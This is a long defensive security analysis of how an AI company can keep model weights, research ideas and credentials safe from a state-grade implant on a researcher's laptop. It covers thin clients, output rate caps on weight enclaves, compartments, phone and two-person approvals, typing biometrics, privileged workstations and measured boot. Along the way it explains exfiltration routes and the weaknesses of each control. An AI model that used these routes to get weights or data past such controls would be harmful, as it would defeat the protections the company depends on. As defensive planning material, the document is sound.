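The researcher's account can't open the weights, so an implant in her session would need a software flaw or someone else's credentials to open them directly.

Her jobs are a weaker point, because they load the weights and return output to her. An implant acting as her could submit a job that returns parts of the weights instead of experiment results, so the company has to control what code runs beside the weights and how much data can leave.

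The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows only tested, signed code to run in the enclaves holding the weights, which would stop an implant from sending its own code straight there. But testing each program separately may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, which leak data by combining operations that are each authorised, and say current AI chips lack mechanisms to prevent them.

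They also propose that hardware at the edge of each enclave cap how fast data can leave, which is meant to work even when nobody detects the theft. The company would set the cap low enough for the size of its models that copying the weights out would take too long to be feasible. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to use encrypted physical media.

Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a figure for the cap. If the cap were 30 kB a second, copying out 1 TB would take 386 days. A language model's legitimate output is mostly text, at roughly 4 bytes per token (a word or part of a word). So the cap would let through about 7,500 tokens a second, enough for 100 AI agents that each write 75 tokens a second.

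The design depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs the company needs to send out. Thiergart and colleagues say that a company needs other controls if they aren't. With 10,000 such agents, the cap would have to rise to 3 MB a second, and 1 TB could leave in under four days. This is a realistic problem, because one of the main uses they have in mind for SL5 is protecting a company close to fully automating its AI research.

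They suggest several ways to reduce the output:

- Remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its responses before they leave.
- Combine results inside the enclave and send out only the necessary information.
- Send out high-level experiment plans, which less capable models outside the enclave then carry out.
- Move systems that need large amounts of data into the enclave.

A thief might also accept a smaller, less accurate copy of the model. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce 1 TB to 250 GB, which the thief could copy out in about 96 days under the cap of 30 kB per second. A company should therefore base its cap on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a rival.

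The cap makes it harder for companies to train one model across several sites, because such training moves a lot of data between them. Thiergart and colleagues accept that it may be infeasible under their rules. An ordinary thin client couldn't work under such a low cap either, since streaming a desktop often takes megabits a second. The cap should therefore cover the systems that hold the weights but not the researcher's desktop.

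Even a perfect cap would not protect everything about a model. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because an adversary could use them for distillation, training another model to imitate the first. An implant that records the answers returned to the researcher collects some of these outputs without access to the weights.

### Research ideas

No useful limit on copying speed can protect a short text. At 30 kB a second, copying 1 TB of weights would take more than a year, but copying a 5,000-character description of a training method would take a sixth of a second.

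Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same distinction between weights and algorithmic insights. Some insights can be passed on in a few lines of code, a brief conversation or one observed screen. Others are large, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. A thin client slows the theft of such a pipeline, but at 9 MB an hour, stealing even 50,000 lines takes only 13 minutes.

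Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how important an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, participants in their workshop said the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

A thief can run stolen weights at once, without doing any research. A stolen idea is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had stolen this method before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made all its later models much more usable.

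Better algorithms also save a lot of money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that algorithmic progress in language models from 2012 to 2023 was worth roughly a threefold increase in computing power each year. On that trend, a rival that stole a year's worth of another company's improvements could match its results with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

The findings on how insights leak rest largely on the judgement of 20 experts, only one of whom is listed as an expert in AI research. A panel with more AI researchers might have put more weight on the practical detail that a short description leaves out. Without that detail, a rival who knows the idea may still spend months getting it to work. But an implant on the researcher's laptop can often capture the detail too, including her settings, failed runs and corrections.

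A thin client also can't stop someone from describing an idea aloud. The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence operations, such as bribing staff or getting them to reveal information in conversation, as the most serious threat to insights. A state intelligence service that finds the remote environment too hard to break into may target the researcher's colleagues instead.

### Limiting what one account can open

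The most useful protection for ideas is to keep most of them out of any one person's reach, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalisation. Their example is a fictional Dr. Chen, who chooses training data at an AI company. She needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. The recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing.

With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. Anyone who compromises that laptop then gets the recipe. At ISL1, the company has good general security but no compartments, so like any employee, she can open the other team's repository. A thin client would keep the file off her laptop, but an implant could still read it through her session.

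At ISL2 staff share sensitive work only with people who need it. The other team sends Dr. Chen only a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data, so an implant on her laptop can steal the summary but not the recipe. At ISL3 the summary goes through a logged channel, and the first transfer between the two teams triggers an alert. At ISL4 each team's data has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every server in Dr. Chen's compartment still can't read the other team's files.

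This scenario is an illustration, not a test, but the reasoning is sound. It also shows that a thin client can help indirectly by keeping files on central servers, where the company can change who has access to them at any time without first finding every copy on its laptops.

Compartments can fail when an AI system has wider access than the people who use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal restricted code in its suggestions. An implant in the researcher's session could pose as her and question the assistant. It could also ask for summaries, which would reduce a large project to a page or two, so the speed of the screen would no longer limit what it could steal. The assistant should therefore have no more access than the person using it.

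### Credentials and the integrity of her work

Stealing a credential, like stealing a research idea, can be very damaging even when little data is taken. An access key may be a few dozen characters long, so one screenshot can capture it. In the LastPass case, two keys from one engineer's vault opened the customer backups.

A thin client lets the company move cloud and cluster keys from the laptop to the remote machine. This protects the keys if someone steals the laptop, but it does little against an implant if the researcher's account can display them. It is better to have a separate service use the keys on her behalf without ever showing them to her. The implant can then use a key through her session, but it can't copy the key and use it after the company closes her account.

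A thin client does even less to protect the integrity of her code and jobs, because an implant can change her code under her name whether the code is on the laptop or in the remote environment.

Central storage makes recovery easier. The remote environment can store a history of every change on servers that neither the laptop nor her account controls, so investigators can compare versions and undo the attacker's edits. The company can also require a second person to approve some of her account's actions.

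Restricting where new code runs also limits the damage. Thiergart and colleagues would let experimental code run without full human review, but only outside the weight enclaves and in confined environments with few privileges. A harmful job could still waste computing time or falsify an experiment, but it should not be able to change the systems around it.

### Cutting off access

Everything the implant does through the thin client has to pass through the jump host and the remote machine, so the company can cap the data rate, record activity or stop a session without relying on the laptop.

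If an organisation suspects a compromise, it can disable the researcher's account, end her sessions, cancel her tokens and rebuild her remote development machine. It has much less control over code stored on a laptop. A remote wipe works only if the laptop is online and carries out the instruction, and an implant that controls the operating system may block the wipe.

Cutting off access does not recover anything the attacker has already copied. It may also fail to remove an attacker who has set up another way in, as the UNC4899 group did with its backdoors. The company also has to discover the compromise before it can cut off access. CircleCI took 13 days after the theft to work out how its attacker had got in. Over ten working days, an implant reading text off the researcher's screen could copy 540 MB, equivalent to 270 projects of 2 MB each.

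### Other ways out of the remote environment

The most important condition for a thin client's copying times to apply is that data has no other way out of the remote environment. If the development machine can reach the internet, an implant can use the researcher's session to upload files from the data centre, bypassing the laptop. Over a 1 Gbit/s connection, uploading 1 TB would take a little over two hours.

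Closing these routes is harder than turning off the clipboard, because developers depend on outside services for software packages, code hosting, cloud storage and AI assistance. A company can keep its own copies of approved packages and block most other connections. It also has to consider whose account is in use on the services it still allows, because a rule that permits all traffic to a code hosting site also permits uploads to an attacker's account there.

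Brass-Gershovich and colleagues begin at ISL3 with data loss prevention tools, which monitor transfers and block those that appear to contain sensitive material. At ISL4 they call for physically isolating from the internet any production systems that use highly sensitive insights, and for banning outside AI coding assistants for developers who work with those insights. Thiergart and colleagues would prohibit all external connections to the SL5 network. These rules would slow everyday research, but each exception is a route the company has to monitor.

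The laptop must also have no other way to reach the company's code or design documents, such as a token for the code hosting service. A company should list every service that holds these files and check whether an ordinary laptop can open it.

### Are thin clients useless against states, or enough?

Against a state intelligence service, a thin client is almost useless for protecting a researcher's ideas and the integrity of her work. An implant on her laptop sees what she sees, can act in her name and may have a year to do it. Given enough time, it can also take the code her account can open.

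The weights are the company's largest asset, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that keeping them only on servers eliminates whole categories of attacks on laptops. A thin client extends part of this benefit to code, because compromising one laptop no longer immediately gives an attacker a copy of a whole repository. If the company also divides its work into 20 compartments and gives each researcher access to only one, a state service has to compromise people in all 20 to learn everything. That takes more time and gives the company more chances to catch one of the implants.

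A thin client is not enough on its own, because the laptop still has to decrypt and display whatever the user reads. ND-ISAC's statement that users can work with sensitive information "without ever storing, processing, or transmitting that data on the endpoint device" is therefore wrong if taken literally. ND-ISAC also make the more careful claim that virtual desktops minimise the consequences of a compromised endpoint, which is true for bulk data if the company has blocked the other ways for data to leave.

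Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't consider remote access from an ordinary laptop secure enough against states. At ISL4 they restrict where staff may connect from, and at ISL5 they prohibit remote work on algorithmic insights altogether. The researcher's company can reasonably use a thin client to help keep a state intelligence service away from its weights, but it should assume an implant on her laptop will reveal every method she works on.

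## Approvals and monitoring that do not depend on the laptop

An implant in the researcher's session can do anything her account can do without further approval. The company can limit this by requiring confirmation from outside the laptop for some actions, such as a prompt on her phone or a colleague's approval. It can also monitor the session from the remote environment. These controls protect code, jobs and settings from changes she didn't make and make it harder for an attacker to reach files she doesn't currently need, but they don't hide her screen from the implant.

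### Confirming an action on a second device

With out-of-band confirmation, the server holds a risky request and sends its details to the researcher's phone over a connection that doesn't pass through the laptop. If she approves, the phone signs the approval with a key that the laptop never has, and the server checks the signature before it acts.

*Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes Google's version, called three-factor authorization. When a production system receives a sensitive request, it acts only with signed approval from a separate service. That service attests that a hardened phone displayed the request to the person who made it, and that the person acknowledged it. The phone has a limited set of apps and extra network monitoring. Google found that staff accepted such restrictions more readily on a phone than on a workstation.

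The phone has to display the action the server is about to carry out, as the server received it. If the laptop supplies the description, an implant can submit a harmful job and describe it as a harmless one. Approving a summary on the laptop's screen gives no protection for the same reason. Bybit's staff approved a theft this way because the page they were shown had been falsified. A phone prompt that reads only "Approve this request?" is no better, because the user still relies on the laptop to know what the request is. The approval signature should also cover the full details of the action and work only once, so that an implant can't attach it to a different action.

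For a training job, those details might include the version of the code, the data it reads, the number of chips it uses and where it writes its output. Nobody can review thousands of lines of code on a phone, so the server could instead show whether a colleague has reviewed that exact version and which files have changed since the last review.

Banks have used similar methods for years, and *IntegriScreen* (Sluganovic, Ulqinaku and colleagues, 2020) describes two of them. Some banks make customers retype the recipient's account number into a separate device, which produces a code for that transaction. Others display the transaction on a phone and ask for confirmation, which is quicker, but people who repeatedly confirm the same kind of thing tend to stop reading it. Retyping does not protect against misleading labels. If malware changes a label on the laptop's form so that a doctor enters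 a dose in the wrong unit, the doctor will type the same wrong number into the second device. That device should therefore display what each value means as well as the value.

A company can't ask for confirmation of everything. If the researcher ran 200 commands a day and spent 15 seconds confirming each, she would lose 50 minutes a day, and she would probably stop reading the prompts within a week. Confirmation makes sense for actions that are rare, damaging and hard to undo:

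- registering a new SSH key, hardware key or multi-factor device
- changing the login rules on the jump host
- giving another account access to sensitive files
- exporting a large amount of data
- deleting logs or backups
- running new code on machines that hold the model weights

In the UNC4899 theft, a prompt on the developer's phone would have let the developer refuse the change to the bastion host's login setting.

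The phone also has to be independent of the laptop in practice. Recent Macs can display and control an iPhone's screen, which would let an implant on the laptop press the approval button, so the company should turn that feature off. If the IT department manages phones and laptops from one console, an attacker who takes over the console may gain control of both. A state intelligence service can also attack the phone directly, but it then has to compromise two devices with different software and keep both compromises hidden, which raises its operating costs.

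### Requiring a second person

Phone confirmation doesn't help if the researcher is dishonest or approves a harmful change by mistake. Many organisations therefore require a second person to approve their most sensitive actions. Thiergart and colleagues include this in the SL5 draft as dual authorisation, a control from NIST's catalogue that requires two authorised people to approve an action. Each company would decide which commands need it, with emphasis on operations involving the protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. For operations on weights, one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of the draft's five levels of staff vetting.

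Thiergart and colleagues want the technology to enforce the rule that two people must agree. One way is to split a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. A written policy would not stop an implant, because the server would still accept commands from one person.

How much a second approver helps depends on how likely the attacker is to have compromised both laptops. Suppose 5% of the company's laptops are compromised. If the compromises are independent, both approvers' laptops are compromised in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of pairs, or one in 400. If the second laptop is 50% likely to be compromised when the first is, the figure is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, or one in 40. That is ten times the rate for independent compromises, but still half the 5% for a single approver.

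A state campaign against one team looks much more like the 50% case. The attackers target people because they work together, and can send them all the same fake job offer or malicious editor extension. They can also use one compromised laptop to message the rest of the team as a trusted colleague. The laptops usually have the same operating system, security software and management tools, so a method that works on one should work on the rest. Barrett and colleagues call identical, centrally managed workstations the key weakness of multi-party approval in large organisations, because an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise them all.

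Approval also protects better when the system picks the approver at random than when the requester chooses. In a team of ten whose laptops each have an independent 5% chance of compromise, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the requester's nine colleagues has a compromised laptop. If the requester can choose the approver, an attacker who controls several laptops will send the request to one of those. Random selection cuts the chance that the request reaches a compromised laptop to 5%. NIST recommends rotating the duty for a different reason, to make it harder for two dishonest employees to collude. Random selection would serve both purposes, though it helps much less once the attacker controls half the team's laptops.

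Barrett and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of approval, with the requester confirming on a hardened phone and a colleague approving through an ordinary web page. An attacker who controls every laptop in the team still needs the requester's phone, and a dishonest requester can't act without a colleague's approval. Against a state attacker, the colleague would be safer using a phone too, since a compromised laptop could display a false request.

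A second approver is useful only if they understand the request and feel able to refuse it. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not want to reject a suspicious request from a manager, particularly one standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or auditing a share of approvals independently. They also prefer approving one specific action to approving broad access. An approver knows what will happen if the request is "run version 212 of this job on 64 chips", but has to trust whoever or whatever is typing if it is "administrator access for two hours".

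Broad access is sometimes unavoidable. Engineers at the British bank Monzo normally change its infrastructure through an automated process, and other engineers must first approve each change in a code review. Some urgent changes have no automated process yet. For those, Monzo (2023) wanted two engineers to be able to raise their privileges together for a limited time. NIST also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when safety depends on an immediate response. An emergency route that skips approval should therefore alert the security team at once, or an attacker will use it to avoid approval.

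### Short-lived privileges

Monzo's engineers hold extra privileges only while they need them, which limits what an attacker can reach through a hijacked session at any given moment. Suppose the researcher has a session open for 30 hours a week and needs permission to change the cluster's settings for two of those hours. If the permission is permanent, an implant can use it for all 30 hours. If it expires after each use, the implant can use it for only two.

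A patient attacker can wait for those two hours each week, which add up to 100 over 50 working weeks, enough time for one malicious change. Short-lived privileges therefore work better against an attacker in a hurry. They work only if the implant can't request them itself. If the researcher gets the permission by clicking a button in her session, the implant can do the same, so the company should require approval from her phone or a colleague before granting it.

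Barrett and colleagues describe several ways to grant temporary access. It can follow a schedule, such as an engineer's turn on call, or depend on group membership that expires. It can also require a business reason that software can check, such as an open support case for the customer whose records the employee wants to see. At an AI company, the researcher might get access to another team's results only while she is assigned a task that involves them. Someone else has to assign the task, since an implant could create one in her name.

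When a privilege expires, the server should also end the sessions and cancel the tokens that depend on it. Otherwise, a connection the attacker opened at 14:00 may still have the privilege after it expires at 16:00. Anything the attacker created in between, such as a new account, may also survive.

Limits on session length are a weaker version of the same idea. Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* recommend that sessions expire at least once a day, but an implant can act again after the next login.

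### Recording sessions and spotting unusual activity

The jump host or the remote machine can record a session, but recordings are often less informative than expected. Barrett and colleagues point out that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many session-capture tools, including those that save command history, and an attacker presumably can too. Even a complete transcript can be hard to read, because some text programs redraw the whole screen and an auditor has to replay the session to understand it. When one SSH connection carries several channels, their contents can also be interleaved.

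Google prefers to replace open-ended command lines with small functions that each do one thing. The log can then record exactly which configuration someone installed or which command they ran, and the company can grant permission for that function alone. This works well for routine operations such as launching a job or restarting a service, but much less well for research, because writing and testing new code is open-ended. A company could reasonably let its researchers keep a command line on their development machines and require narrow functions for everything that reaches the cluster or other people's data.

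The alarms most likely to catch an implant are those triggered by what it does with data, such as when an account opens a project it has never touched, reads hundreds of files in an afternoon or registers a new key. Decoys such as a false design document can also help, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open one and any attempt deserves investigation. A decoy won't catch an implant that only records what the researcher opens herself.

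Google splits log review between two groups. Teammates review emergency access, because they can tell whether a colleague had a reason to look at an unusual resource. A central team looks for outside attackers, who may do one slightly odd thing in each of several teams. It can also add alarms that few people in the company know about, so an attacker who has been reading staff messages is less likely to have learned of them.

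A researcher is usually the person best placed to recognise a false command issued under her account. A company could send a short daily list to her phone, showing the jobs launched, shared files changed and keys registered under that account. Checking it would take her a minute or two, and an implant on the laptop couldn't edit the list.

### Typing-rhythm checks

People differ in how long they hold each key and how long they pause between keys. Software can build a profile of a user's typing rhythm and compare it with the keystrokes that arrive later in the session, so the check continues after login.

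Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, tested this on an existing collection of free typing by 75 people. They combined the scores of four neural networks, each trained to tell one person's typing from another's. If the typing looks wrong, their system asks the user to type a password and checks that typing rhythm too.

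A much larger test gave better results. In *KVC-onGoing*, Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) ran an open competition on typing data from more than 185,000 people. The desktop test used 15,000 people whose typing was not in the training data. For each person, the software built a profile from five sentences and tried to recognise the same person in ten more. It also compared the profile with 20 sentences typed by other people, half of them of the same sex and age group.

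Both tests include an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the software accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine users. They also include a stricter setting that lets fewer impostors through. The last column applies each error rate to 1,000 honest staff.

| Test and setting | Impostors accepted | Genuine users rejected | False alarms per check, 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
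| Dibya and colleagues, equal error | 10.05% | 10.05% | About 100 |
| Dibya and colleagues, stricter | 5% | 16.47% | About 165 |
| Stragapede and colleagues, equal error | 3.33% | 3.33% | About 33 |
| Stragapede and colleagues, stricter | 1% | 11.96% | About 120 |

If the company checked everyone once an hour for six hours a day, the stricter setting of the 2026 system would produce almost 1,000 false alarms a day, more than any security team could investigate. If each alarm prompted the user for a password instead, a false alarm would be only a small interruption, but an implant that has recorded the password and the user's typing rhythm may be able to reproduce both.

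The company could raise an alarm only after three failed checks in a row. This would cut the 120 false alarms to about two if failures were independent, but they are not, since someone with a sore wrist or a new keyboard may fail every check that day. Typing also changes over time. In a separate collection of typed passwords, Dibya and colleagues found statistically significant changes in two-thirds of users over 110 days. In the larger test, each person typed all 15 sentences in one sitting on one device, so error rates would probably be higher in everyday use.

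These checks also take time. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018) tested 736 people, and its software caught 92.25% of impostors within 385 keystrokes. An attacker may need fewer than 100 to enter a command that launches a job or changes a setting.

The more basic problem with typing-rhythm checks is that their evidence comes through the laptop. An implant that has logged the researcher's keystrokes for a month also has their timing, and can send commands at her pace. The error rates above are for other people typing normally, not for malware that imitates a recorded user. The implant can also avoid the keyboard altogether by using an extra SSH channel. Typing-rhythm checks may catch someone who sits down at an unlocked laptop, but they add little against a state-grade implant.

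### Trusted keyboards, screens and cameras

Some researchers have tried to protect the input and display so that a user can safely use a server from a compromised computer. The most ambitious attempt is *Fidelius*, the design with hardware dongles and a protected enclave, formally published in 2019. It can stop the laptop from changing information and, unlike a confirmation on a phone, from reading it.

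The user has to trust the enclave, both dongles, the keyboard and the display. *Fidelius* used Intel's SGX for the enclave, but acknowledged that recent side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as patterns of memory use, had left SGX not secure enough for this purpose. Intel has since dropped SGX from its mainstream laptop processors. The design also depends on the user noticing small lights that show when the protection is on, and earlier studies found that people often ignore such signals.

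*Fidelius* remained a prototype built from hobbyist Raspberry Pi computers. It protects fields in web forms, such as a card number. Typed characters took about a fifth of a second to appear. Protecting the researcher's whole editor would mean moving a much larger program into the enclave, where any flaw in that program could let malware in. Cloud Terminal, an earlier design that *Fidelius* cites, comes closer to what the researcher needs because it ran only a small secure thin client on the user's computer and did most of the work on a server. None of the designs before *Fidelius* came into wide use. Microsoft announced one of them, Palladium, in 2003 and scaled it back two years later.

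Sluganovic and colleagues replaced the special hardware with a phone. While the user fills in a form on the laptop, the phone reads the text on the screen through its camera and sends it to the server separately. The server accepts the form only if the laptop has sent the same values. To prevent an implant from changing a field while the user is looking elsewhere, the phone allows changes only in the field being edited. In tests with three mobile devices, the prototype consistently detected more than 98% of the simulated attacks.

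The user has to trust the phone completely, and Sluganovic and colleagues do not try to keep the data private from the laptop. Their method also needs a form with a known layout, so it could protect the page where the researcher submits a job but not a code editor, where text moves constantly. The camera adds a risk at an AI company, because an attacker who compromised a phone pointed at her screen all day could use it to steal her code.

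At least one security company, Keystrike, sells a product with the narrower aim of proving that a person physically pressed the keys. *The RDP Trap* (Vigfusson, 2025), an article written for the company, describes workstation software that signs each keystroke and mouse click with a key in the laptop's security chip. Software on the server discards any input without a valid, recent signature. If this works as described, it should stop an attacker who connects from another machine with stolen credentials, as well as simple malware that generates keystrokes through the operating system's ordinary functions, as in Ripka's demonstration.

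A kernel implant that controls the software between the keyboard and the signing chip may be able to submit its own keystrokes for signing, because the chip signs what the laptop's software gives it. Vigfusson's claim that nobody can fake the input without the physical hardware is therefore too strong for a laptop with such an implant. Keystrokes would be harder to fake if the keyboard signed them in its own hardware, although the implant could still change what the researcher sees and so trick her into typing the wrong thing. A buyer should ask where the signing happens and whether the server also checks file transfers and extra SSH channels, which involve no keystrokes.

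### Cutting off a compromised session

When the company finds an implant, it has to close the attacker's routes in an order that doesn't let the attacker back in through a route that is still open. The security team should work from devices it has good reason to trust and avoid discussing the case in any chat or mailbox accessible from the researcher's laptop.

1. **Disable the account and end its sessions.** Disabling comes first, because an implant can use a working account to open new sessions as fast as the company closes the old ones. Open SSH and remote desktop connections may survive the change, so an administrator has to end them at the jump host.
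2. **Cancel tokens and block the device.** This includes the tokens that renew other tokens, the laptop's certificate and any cloud credentials. Some temporary cloud credentials work until they expire unless an administrator adds a rule that refuses them.
3. **Isolate the laptop.** The team should disconnect it from every network but leave it running until specialists have copied its memory, which may contain the only trace of the implant.
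4. **Remove what the account created.** New keys, accounts, scheduled jobs and changed login rules can all give the attacker another way in.
5. **Replace the secrets she could read.** Those that open the most systems come first. She must not type any new password on the old laptop.
6. **Rebuild and review.** The company rebuilds her development machine and has someone check every change made in her name, including code that colleagues have already merged.

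The first three steps should take minutes. Vigfusson says Keystrike's product can trigger them automatically when it detects false input. Automation makes sense for an alarm that is rarely wrong, but a company that let typing-rhythm checks trigger these steps could lock out more than 100 honest staff at a time.

There is a case for waiting before cutting off a compromised laptop. If a state service controls several laptops, cutting off one would alert it to hide its access to the others. If one compromise makes each colleague's laptop 50% likely to be compromised too, as assumed earlier, a team of ten would have about four or five more. The company should therefore examine the whole team's devices and prepare to cut them off together. It shouldn't wait long, particularly if the account can reach the weights or change shared code, because the attacker keeps working in the meantime.

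Thiergart and colleagues expect a company to suspend access when signs of risk appear, with security, legal and personnel staff working together. The personnel work is delicate because log entries under the researcher's name do not prove that she did anything wrong.

### What to assume the attacker has

The company then has to decide how far back the theft goes. If it can't determine when the implant arrived, the safe starting point is the last time it had good evidence that the laptop was clean, which may be the day the company issued it.

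The company should assume that the attacker has everything the researcher typed, pasted or displayed from that date on, including colleagues' messages and her personal passwords. It should assume the same of conversations near the laptop, which has a microphone and a camera. The attacker may also have any file that her account could open. The company can rule out a file only if logs outside the laptop's control are complete enough to show that nobody read it.

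Her account couldn't open the weights directly, so the company should separately check the jobs she appears to have launched and how much data left the machines holding the weights. If those records are intact and show nothing unusual, the company can reasonably conclude that the attacker didn't copy the weights through her session.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that losing algorithmic insights could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. With a list of the methods that appeared on the researcher's screen, the company at least knows which advantages it can no longer count on.

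## Trusted devices, controlled rooms and bans on remote work

Approvals and monitoring can limit what an implant does in the researcher's name, but they can't stop it from reading her screen. To protect what she reads, the company has to keep implants off the device she uses. If the company can't be confident of that, it can refuse connections from outside its premises.

### Browse-down

The researcher's laptop is risky largely because she also reads email and browses the web on it. The NCSC recommends "browse-down" instead of "browse-up". With browse-down, she would do her sensitive work from a clean device that never opens web pages or outside email itself. When she needs the web, she would use the clean device to open a separate, less trusted environment, either a virtual machine on the same device or a remote machine reached over remote desktop or a shell.

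With a remote machine, browse-down reverses the usual thin-client arrangement. The clean device only displays the browser, which runs on a machine whose compromise the company can tolerate. If a malicious page takes over the browser, the attacker can read the user's webmail but can't see her code editor or type into it. To get further, the attacker has to exploit a flaw in the software that displays the remote browser or, if the browser runs in a virtual machine instead, break out of that virtual machine. A state intelligence service may know of a flaw that lets it do so, so browse-down makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

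Any sharing between the two environments weakens the separation. The Australian Signals Directorate advises disabling drag and drop, shared clipboards and shared folders where possible. If the researcher can paste an error message into a search engine, she may leak a line of code. Pasting into the clean environment is more dangerous to the integrity of her work, because an attacker who controls a web page can choose what she runs when she pastes a command from it into her terminal.

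### Privileged access workstations

A privileged access workstation is a locked-down computer that an organisation reserves for sensitive work. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* describes three levels of device, all of which the organisation manages centrally.

| | Enterprise | Specialised | Privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Users may install their own | Only approved applications | Only what the sensitive work needs |
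| Web | Most sites | Most sites | Only an approved list |
| Email | Yes | Yes | No |
| User can administer the device | Yes | No | No |
| Personal devices may enrol | Yes | No | No |

Microsoft suggests the enterprise level for "general developers", but that is too weak for the AI researcher because she can change training code and launch jobs on the cluster. The specialised level would stop her installing a malicious program by accident, but she would still read email on the device she works from. Only the privileged level meets the NCSC's test for browse-down. Microsoft accepts that a second computer and a second account for everyday work are inconvenient, but calls them necessary for people whose accounts could damage most of the organisation.

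The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends a physically separate workstation without internet or email access. The workstation's firewall should allow remote connections only to the jump host, and the organisation should block traffic between the workstation and ordinary computers. Updates should come from an internal server.

These network rules also make recording less useful to an attacker. An implant on an ordinary laptop can upload screenshots to almost any website. On a workstation that can reach only the jump host and an update server, the implant has to send them through one of those systems, where the company can monitor the traffic. If staff manage cloud services from the workstation, the agency accepts a jump host that can reach only the necessary internet addresses.

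Microsoft's *Deploy Cloud Privileged Access Workstations* suggests that organisations that can't afford physical workstations consider virtual ones in a dedicated, tightly controlled environment. If the researcher opened the virtual workstation from her everyday laptop, she would be browsing up again and would lose the main benefit of a physical workstation. The virtual workstation is safe only if the device she uses to open it is also clean.

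A company should also set up these workstations before an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate found that attackers had gained significant privileged access in most of the government network compromises it responded to. Its responders commonly recommend building a secure administration environment, but building one during an incident takes people away from removing the attacker.

More formal guidance has recently appeared. The UK's NCSC announced a set of principles in *Privileged access workstations* (2025). The European standards body ETSI has published specifications including *Privileged Access Workstations; Part 2* (2025), on connectivity, and *Privileged Access Workstations; Part 3* (2026), on system integration.

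### Measured boot and attestation

A locked-down workstation protects the remote environment only if the company can tell that workstation from an altered one. Parsons (2021), in *Zero Trust & Privileged Administrator Access*, points out that an attacker with enough privileges can undermine a software agent that reports the device's health. Attestation relies on a security chip instead. It uses measured boot, in which the laptop records each piece of software before running it:

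1. When the laptop starts, a small piece of built-in code runs first. It computes a hash of the firmware, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the firmware changes.
2. The code sends the hash to the security chip. The chip combines it with the value already in one of its registers, hashes the result and stores that as the new value.
3. The firmware does the same for the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system. The boot loader then does it for the kernel.
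4. When the laptop asks to connect, the company's server sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with its register values, using a key that never leaves the chip.
5. The server checks the signature and confirms that the key belongs to one of the company's laptops. It then compares the values with those that approved software produces, and refuses the connection if they differ.

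In symbols, if *R* is the register's value, *m* is the hash of the next component and *H* is the hash function, the update is:

*R*(new) = *H*(*R*(old), *m*)

Software can add to such a register but can't set it to a chosen value, and the register resets only when the laptop restarts. If an attacker replaces the boot loader, the genuine firmware records the false boot loader's hash before running it, so the register has the wrong value. The false boot loader can add more hashes, but to hide the change it would have to restore the correct value, which is one of about 10^77 possible values with a 256-bit hash function.

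Measured boot only records what ran. Secure boot is a separate feature that blocks software without an approved signature. A company should use both, because secure boot stops many altered systems from starting, and attestation lets the server use the measured boot record to check what started.

### Attacks that attestation misses

The registers record the state of the software at startup. If the researcher starts her laptop at 09:00 and an attacker exploits a flaw in the kernel at 11:00, the registers still hold the 09:00 values. The laptop will pass every later check, whether the server requests a new signature at noon or every ten minutes.

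Attestation also identifies software without showing that it is safe. A kernel with an undiscovered flaw still produces the approved value, as does one with a known flaw until the company removes that version from its list.

Malicious firmware is a harder problem, because no earlier code can measure the code that takes the first measurement. An attacker who alters that code can make it report the hash of the genuine firmware and then run something else. Thiergart and colleagues warn that anyone who can modify an AI chip's firmware can disable its attestation along with its other protections. They propose that these chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer and check the signature with keys built into the hardware.

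This rule covers AI chips in weight enclaves, but the reasoning also applies to laptops. Signature checks would not stop a state service that had stolen the manufacturer's signing key or tampered with the hardware before delivery. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to control how they buy privileged workstations as well as how they configure them.

A compromised laptop might also pass the server's request to a clean company laptop and return that laptop's response. To prevent this, the company can tie the encrypted connection to a key in the same chip that signs the registers. The server can then verify that the laptop it checked is the one at the other end of the session.

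Despite these gaps, attestation is useful against a state service. Instead of altering the operating system's files and waiting for the next restart, an attacker has to break in again after each start, hide below the measurements, or hide in software that the measurements don't cover.

### CloudClient

Parsons notes that the health measurements in general-purpose operating systems do not cover much of the vulnerable software people run, including third-party drivers and applications. If an attacker compromises one of those applications, the device may still pass its measured boot check.

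A British government research project called CloudClient tried to close this gap. According to MSP Channel's *CloudClient*, the NCSC's predecessor started it so that employees of one department could safely reach their own online services from another organisation's equipment, so the departments needed a way to check the health of devices they didn't own.

CloudClient extended the measurements to all firmware and software on the device. The device could then use a standard attestation protocol to prove to a server that everything running on it was authorised and unaltered. Temenos' *Paradox Datasheet* (2022) adds that the design avoided writing sensitive data to storage.

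Parsons works for Becrypt, which supplies Paradox, the operating system that came out of the project. He says organisations use Paradox across critical national infrastructure, but he gives no test results.

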